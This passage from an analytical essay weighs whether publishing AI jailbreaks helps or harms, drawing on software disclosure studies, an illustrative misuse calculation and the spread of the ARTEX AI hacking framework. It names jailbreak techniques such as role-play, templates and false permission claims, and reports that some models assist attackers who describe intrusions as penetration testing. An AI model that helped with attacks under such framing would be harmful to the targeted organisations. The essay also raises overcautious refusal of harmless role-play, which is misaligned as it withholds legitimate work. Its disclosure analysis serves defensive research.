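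They found 18 such flaws, including 11 that nobody had previously connected with secret attacks. These attacks lasted 312 days on average, and in one case 30 months. For 15 of the 18 flaws, they reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks on a flaw rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

Part of that increase comes from the way Bilge and Dumitras counted. Before disclosure they counted downloads of the malicious files, and afterwards they counted detections by Symantec's antivirus software. They also searched for exact copies of known files, so they missed early attacks that used altered ones.

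All 18 flaws were already under attack when they were disclosed, so the study can't show what happens when a researcher publishes a flaw that no criminal knows about. The attacks may also have caused some of the disclosures, because security companies often learn of a flaw when an attack spreads far enough for someone to notice. Such an attack might have kept growing even without the disclosure.

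Still, a change in counting method probably can't explain an increase of several orders of magnitude. Bilge and Dumitras think criminals saw exploits work for others and built them into their own malware.

But more attacks don't necessarily mean more harm. A spy who breaks into one defense company may do more damage than a thousand failed attacks on home computers. Disclosure makes that spy's work harder, because antivirus companies can start looking for the exploit and the software's maker can fix the flaw. Some buyers of secret flaws pay in installments and stop when a patch appears. In 2011, attackers sent the file used to break into the security firm RSA to 15 organizations in the two weeks before the flaw became public, apparently to use it as much as they could.

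### Faster patches and earlier attacks

People who favor immediate publication accept that it attracts attackers. They think the danger makes companies write patches sooner.

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues tested whether publicity puts pressure on companies to fix flaws in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010). They used records from CERT, a US center that coordinates reports of flaws, and from the security website SecurityFocus. At any given moment, a company that had not yet patched a flaw was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch if the flaw was public. Companies also patched severe flaws faster. The result supports the idea that publicity puts pressure on companies, but people choose which flaws to publish, so some of the difference may come from the flaws themselves.

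A patch protects only the people who install it, and attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old and new code. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, compared attacks on three kinds of flaws: secret ones, public ones without a patch, and public ones with a patch. On average, the patched flaws attracted the most attacks. But when a company patched a flaw that was already public, attacks fell. When it patched a secret flaw, attacks spiked and then gradually declined, presumably because most attackers first learned of the flaw from the patch.

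Neither study compares a researcher who publishes immediately with one who tells the company first. Ransbotham and Mitra made that comparison in *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (2011), using security alerts from 960 clients of an American security company. After immediate disclosure, attacks began sooner and reached slightly more of the clients, but the total number of attacks was slightly lower.

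This effect is much smaller than the one in the Symantec data, but it is probably a better guide to how a researcher's choice affects the number of attacks. Both groups of flaws eventually became public, and the researcher decided only when that happened and whether the company had a head start. But the comparison isn't an experiment, and researchers who publish immediately may find different kinds of flaws from those who wait.

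Newer evidence concerns exploit code, which saves an attacker the work of turning a description of a flaw into an attack. The security company Trustwave ran decoy systems in six countries for six months. SC Media reports that they received traffic from more than 38,000 internet addresses. In February 2023, Fortinet patched a serious flaw in FortiNAC, its network access control product. Researchers published demonstration code the following week, and attacks on the decoys followed within six days, according to Dark Reading's *Botnets Send Exploits Within Days to Weeks After Published PoC*.

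The timing suggests that the attackers used the published code, but they could also have worked from the patch, which had come out earlier. Finding out which they used would require a comparison with similar flaws for which nobody published code. As a rough guide to how fast attackers move in general, Bilge and Dumitras found that, of the flaws in their data that were exploited only after disclosure, 42% were attacked within 30 days of it.

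### When publication helps defenders more

None of these results automatically applies to AI. Shevlane and Dafoe explain why the balance differs between fields, and their explanation applies to jailbreaks if we take it one part at a time.

If attackers would soon find a flaw themselves, publishing it gives them little, and keeping it secret leaves defenders unprepared. For software, the best evidence on how often others find the same flaws comes from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that had rare access to more than 200 secret flaws, as *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017) describes. In a typical year, outsiders found only about 5.7% of them. Disclosing most of those flaws was therefore not urgent, at least if the people who held them weren't using them for attacks.

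Simple jailbreaks, such as a false claim of permission, are probably easier for attackers to rediscover. A universal jailbreak for a well-guarded model is much harder to find, as the 1,700 hours of unsuccessful testing on Anthropic's defenses suggest. The argument that attackers already have a disclosed jailbreak is therefore strongest for the simple ones, which matter least.

The effect of disclosure also depends on what defenders would learn from it. Shevlane and Dafoe distinguish a publication that helps people build a defense from one that only warns them of a danger. A warning is useless to people who already know about the danger, and some technical details help only the attacker; a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge, for example, doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

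An exact jailbreak prompt helps with defense, but the tester can give it to the provider privately. Publishing it also puts pressure on the company, warns its competitors and customers, and perhaps leads some outside researchers to look for a better fix. Only the outside research really depends on releasing the prompt itself.

Shevlane and Dafoe then ask whether a fix exists and how easily it spreads. Here the two main kinds of AI model differ from each other as much as from ordinary software:

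| | Ordinary software | Model on a provider's servers | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can make the repair | The maker | The provider | The maker, for new versions, or whoever runs a copy |
| How the repair reaches users | They install an update | At once, for everybody | They replace their copy or add a filter |
| How long the repair lasts | Usually for good | Often for one prompt, less reliably for a method | Until someone removes it from their copy |
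| What attackers learn from the repair | Where the flaw was | Little beyond the fact that the prompt fails | Possibly something, by comparing versions |

Attacks on software persist after disclosure partly because customers have to install the fix and attackers can reverse-engineer it. Both problems largely disappear when a model runs on the provider's servers. A provider that acts within days could therefore end most misuse of a published prompt much faster than a software company can protect its slowest customers.

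Some providers act much faster than others. Anthropic took about two and a half weeks to block the technique that Amazon had found, while xAI sent only an automated reply to Barton-Cooper's report. A tester who publishes in the hope of a quick repair may not get one, depending on the provider.

### Whether a repair holds

A software patch usually permanently removes a flaw. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a weakness is "baked into the fundamentals of the system" or whether a superficial change can remove it. Jailbreaks can exploit either kind of weakness. A provider can block a particular prompt, but a method such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking can produce many more.

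Their paper describes a similar problem with attacks on physical infrastructure. A drone can reach an oil facility by more routes than guards can block. A provider that blocks one wording at a time faces much the same problem. It does better by recognizing what the different wordings have in common, which some providers have managed for whole classes of jailbreaks.

Maple and colleagues point out, however, that developers who recognize the form of a jailbreak may train a model to reject anything that looks like one, even if the request inside is harmless. The model could then refuse a novelist who uses role-play for a legitimate story. The researchers suggest reading safety scores alongside capability scores, because a system that does nothing would score perfectly on safety.

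Their benchmark used only known techniques, so it also gives some evidence about how well repairs last in open-weight models. Role-play and ready-made templates, which people have used since the first popular chatbots, were still among the most effective techniques. The share of unsafe answers rose most for violent crime and for weapons that kill indiscriminately. Despite years of publicity, the makers of some of these models had evidently not blocked even the best-known methods, though the publicity may have helped with some of the larger models.

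Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its maker can fix only the next version. Defending the existing copies is then up to the companies and hospitals that run them, which can add their own filters if they know about the danger. A general warning may be enough to make them act, and the exact prompt would mainly help those with the staff to test a filter against it.

People who run their own copy of an open-weight model to misuse it won't add a filter to block a published jailbreak, but they often don't need the jailbreak because they can retrain the model to stop refusing. Publishing a jailbreak prompt for such a model therefore does most of its harm through copies that other people host, such as a customer-service chatbot whose owner never updates it.

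If a jailbreak works on four companies' models, a quick repair by one of them is less useful because misusers can move to whichever company is slowest. A private report to all four would avoid this, but each additional recipient could leak it. When a jailbreak works on many models, a coordination center of the kind Longpre and Appel proposed would probably prevent more misuse than a faster repair at any single company.

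### How fast a repair has to be

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on how quickly the provider fixes a jailbreak. Suppose a few malicious users have already found one and use it 10 times a day. A tester then finds it too. If the tester says nothing, the provider discovers and fixes it after 90 days. If the tester publishes it, misuse rises to 100 times a day until the provider fixes it.

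| What the tester does | Misuses per day | Days until the fix | Total misuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 10 | 90 | 900 |
| Publishes, and the provider is quick | 100 | 7 | 700 |
| Publishes, and the provider is slow | 100 | 30 | 3,000 |
| Reports privately | 10 | 30 | 300 |

Publishing does less harm than silence only if the provider fixes the flaw soon enough:

*break-even time = 900 misuses ÷ 100 misuses per day = 9 days*

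A private report leads to fewer attacks than either alternative, even though the provider takes 30 days to fix the jailbreak. Publishing the jailbreak would do as well only if the provider fixed it within 3 days. Coordinated disclosure is based on this calculation, which holds as long as the provider reads the reports it receives.

Suppose a tester reports a jailbreak, waits the usual 90 days and gets no answer, while people misuse it 10 times a day. If publishing it now would get it fixed in 7 days, with 700 misuses in that time, publishing reduces total misuse if the provider would otherwise have left the flaw open for more than another 70 days. The tester can't know that, but three months without an answer is some evidence that the provider would have.

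The result is sensitive to the other assumptions as well:

- **Nobody else knows.** If no misuser has found the jailbreak or would find it before the fix, silence costs nothing, and publishing is worse however fast the provider is.
- **The fix is partial.** If the repair stops nine attempts in ten, 10 misuses a day continue after publication, as many as before it.
- **The jailbreak transfers.** If it works equally well on a second model whose provider takes 30 days, publishing leads to 700 + 3,000 = 3,700 misuses. Silence leads to 1,800 if both providers would have found the flaw after 90 days.
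- **The copies are permanent.** If misuse of an open-weight model rises to 100 a day and nobody fixes the copies, the total passes 900 on the tenth day and keeps growing.

The calculation also treats every misuse as equally harmful. The few people who find a jailbreak on their own may be more dangerous than the many who copy it, which would make publication look better than the totals suggest. For weapons of mass destruction, publication looks much worse, because a single success by someone who copied the jailbreak could outweigh everything else.

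### ARTEX after its removal from GitHub

A tester who regrets publishing something may try to withdraw it, as the developer of ARTEX, an AI hacking framework, did in October 2026. ARTEX connects to almost any language model and runs a team of AI agents that look for weak points in a network, break in and copy data. It attacks computer systems rather than jailbreaking models, but anyone could download and run it, as with the automated tools that some jailbreak researchers release.

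The developer of ARTEX uses the name Autumn-27. According to Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, press reports have identified this person as Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer. The developer had also written ScopeSentry, a widely used Chinese tool for scanning networks. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* dates ARTEX's release to late July 2026 and describes it as a legitimate tool for authorized penetration testing.

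On October 7 the security company CrowdStrike reported that an attacker had used ARTEX to steal data from South Korean financial institutions. The next day Autumn-27 denied any connection with the attacks and announced that the project would become closed source. *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* (Cox, 2026) quotes the statement, in which the developer called malicious use "entirely counter to my original intent".

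Taking down ARTEX's code didn't stop the tool from spreading. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 ARTEX consoles, the web pages from which people control the tool, on the public internet between June 1 and November 24. They recognized the consoles by a small icon that every version shares. Of these consoles, 7,596, or about 90%, first appeared after the developer took the code down. The number of new consoles rose from fewer than 10 a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week after the removal.

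We cannot conclude that the removal caused the increase, because ARTEX was only about ten weeks old when it disappeared from GitHub and its use was already growing quickly. The other 831 consoles appeared before the removal. If August contributed fewer than 10 a week, nearly 800 of them must date from September and the first week of October, or roughly 140 a week. We would expect most users of a popular new tool to arrive later anyway.

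Publicity is another likely cause. CrowdStrike's report came out the day before the developer's statement, and an English translation of the tool appeared on GitHub the day the original disappeared. The FBI issued a warning about ARTEX on November 13, and a week later people were copying the translation about once every two minutes. Bostrom would call this an attention hazard. It put the FBI in a difficult position, because potential victims needed a warning that could also draw attention to the tool. It seems safest to conclude that removing the code didn't stop a spread already under way, and may have publicized the tool further.

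A console isn't proof of misuse either, as The Hacker News notes that many belong to researchers and red teams. The count goes by internet address, so a person who moves to a new server is counted twice. Half of the consoles were reachable for no more than about eight days, which would fit both curious people trying out the tool and attackers who change servers to avoid detection.

The security company Censys looked more closely at a smaller set of computers with exposed consoles, which *ARTEX* (Lake, 2026) puts at 1,465. TechRadar reports that 155 of them, or about 11%, also ran at least one tool common in attacks, such as Cobalt Strike. About 650 of the 1,465 belonged to two groups of identically configured machines, so the number of separate installations was closer to 815.

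Actual misuse could be lower or higher than 11%. Security firms use Cobalt Strike for authorized tests, so some of the 155 may have been legitimate. But the figure may also miss attackers who keep other tools on a different server or hide the console from the public internet. Testers and criminals are hard to tell apart because they install the same software, and providers face the same problem with jailbreaks.

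Some of the misuse is beyond doubt. Besides the Korean thefts, Microsoft linked ARTEX to a break-in at the software company ConnectWise, where the attackers at one point made 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute. The FBI says that people with little technical skill can now run complex attacks on several targets at once. Attackers who use ARTEX mostly connect it to DeepSeek's cheap Flash models, partly because these show no observable resistance when someone describes the work as penetration testing, so the attackers don't need a published jailbreak to get the models' help.

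Like ARTEX's makers, ThreatBook couldn't recall its tool, CyberStrikeAI. It discontinued the open-source version after attackers abused it, but independent copies remain available (The Hacker News, *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI*, 2026). Separately, the nonprofit Shadowserver found about 4,200 exposed installations of AI hacking tools worldwide (Abdullahi, *Shadowserver Finds 4,000+ Exposed AI Hacking Tool Instances*, 2026).

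A developer therefore has to decide what to withhold before the first release, and even withholding may only delay the spread of a tool. Shevlane and Dafoe recount how OpenAI held back the larger versions of its GPT-2 model in 2019 for fear that people would use them to produce fake news. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version, partly to show that withholding it was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe answer that one shouldn't judge withholding by what the most capable people can do, because many who could use a finished tool couldn't have rebuilt it from a paper. AI agents that turn papers into working programs are weakening that argument.

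### Measuring the effect of a published jailbreak

To replace the invented numbers with real ones, someone would have to count how often people misused a model before and after a jailbreak became public. None of the best-known recent work makes this comparison. Maple and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues, and Nikolić and colleagues measured how well jailbreaks work, while Google, Anthropic and Cisco Talos described particular attackers. The claim that publishing jailbreaks increases misuse and the claim that it reduces misuse therefore both rest on analogy and reasoning.

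The software studies suggest how a provider could better measure the effect of disclosure on attacks. It could search its stored prompts for a published jailbreak and compare how often the jailbreak was used before and after publication. The earlier uses would show how many people had already found it, which is the hardest number for an outsider to guess.

Like the number of ARTEX consoles, a rise in a jailbreak's use after disclosure would be weak evidence of harm unless the provider separated misusers from testers and curious people. The provider would also have to look at total misuse, since a criminal who switches from an old jailbreak to a new one raises the new one's count without doing more harm.

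Researchers could compare misuse of published jailbreaks with misuse of similar ones that testers reported privately. If misuse of the private ones stayed low until the provider fixed them, while misuse of the published ones rose, publication would be the likely cause. The two groups would have to be alike in strength and in the models they affect, because testers may be more likely to report dangerous jailbreaks privately. A provider that runs a bounty could also choose at random when to let testers publish jailbreaks it has already fixed, then see whether misusers adapt them into new ones.

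Any such study needs records from before publication, which providers keep only for a limited time. Google keeps Gemini prompts for up to 55 days, so it would have at most that long after a jailbreak was published to save evidence of who had used it earlier.
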